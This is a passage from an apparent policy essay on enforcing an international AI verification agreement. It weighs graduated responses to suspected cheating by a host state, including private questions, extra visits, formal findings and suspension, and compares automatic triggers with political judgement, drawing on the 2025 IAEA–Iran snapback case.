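| Step | Cost if the host is honest | Benefit if it is cheating | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
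| Private question | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Extra visit under managed access | 3 | 30 | 9% |
| Delay to one shipment | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Formal finding, reported to all parties | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Suspension of the agreement | 180 | 60 | 75% |

With these figures, the relying party would only ask a private question at 7%, after one clean check. At 27%, after a refusal that many honest hosts might also have given, it would press for a visit on agreed terms. At 79%, after the host had rejected those terms too, it could justify suspension.

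The order of the steps matters too. A private question lets an honest host correct a mistake without embarrassment and gives a cheating host a chance to stop before its prestige is at stake. But it also alerts a cheating host, which could then destroy evidence, so inspectors should first secure whatever they can. If these steps would take longer than the breakout time, the parties also need the pause or slowdown proposed for refusals.

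A formal finding of non-compliance can have consequences that inspectors don't control. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gave the agency's board the full account it had requested of Iran's cooperation and of the agency's ability to verify Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack, but a host that remembers it may see a formal finding as a military danger, and inspectors may hesitate longer before making one.

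### Automatic triggers or political judgement

Under a strict trigger, a consequence follows as soon as a defined event occurs, with no vote. This saves time, which a relying party badly needs if the forbidden run takes days. It also makes the threat more believable, because the host's friends in the supplier's capital have no vote to influence. A licence that expires by itself has the same advantage.

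Given the false-alarm figures, if a single alarm automatically suspended the agreement, a host with 200 honest sites would have a 98% chance of triggering suspension within a year. A party that wanted to leave could also set off the trigger on purpose and blame the rule. And if the threshold were precise, a cheating host would know exactly how far it could go without triggering suspension, and may cheat up to that limit.

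Iran's case shows that a strict trigger can restore sanctions even when some permanent members of the Security Council object. Under the arrangements that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal, a participating state could start the return of earlier UN sanctions by reporting a serious breach. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back into effect the next month, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

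The trigger imposed the penalty automatically but did not reopen the sites, and any further step again depended on governments. In a September statement to the IAEA's board, the U.S. government had already complained that Iran's new law placed undue conditions on its cooperation (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). In November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged, but that full inspections had not resumed. On 20 November, the U.S. government asked the board for a clear mandate on what the agency should now verify and report (*U.S. Statement*, 2025).

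Political judgement can take account of things that no rule foresaw, such as a missile strike that cuts off the cameras. It also lets a government weigh a breach against everything else it wants from the host, which is both an advantage and a weakness. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an inspectorate for AI may be necessary but would not resolve geopolitical disputes. He is more hopeful about risks that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as AI that makes biological weapons easy to build. Governments that share a fear of such a risk are also more likely to use their discretion to act against a breach.

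Whether a response should start automatically depends on how easily the parties can reverse it. They can end extra visits, restore slowed links between chips or release a held shipment within days or weeks, so these measures can start automatically when two different checks raise an alarm or a deadline for access passes. With the figures above, false alarms would trigger them against an honest host with 200 sites about once every 12 years, not counting deadlines it misses. Suspending the agreement would be much harder to reverse, so it should require a decision by governments. To prevent governments from avoiding that decision, the agreement can set a date by which each must publish its answer and reasons, and keep the automatic measures in force until the host has let the inspectors in and they have resolved the alarm.
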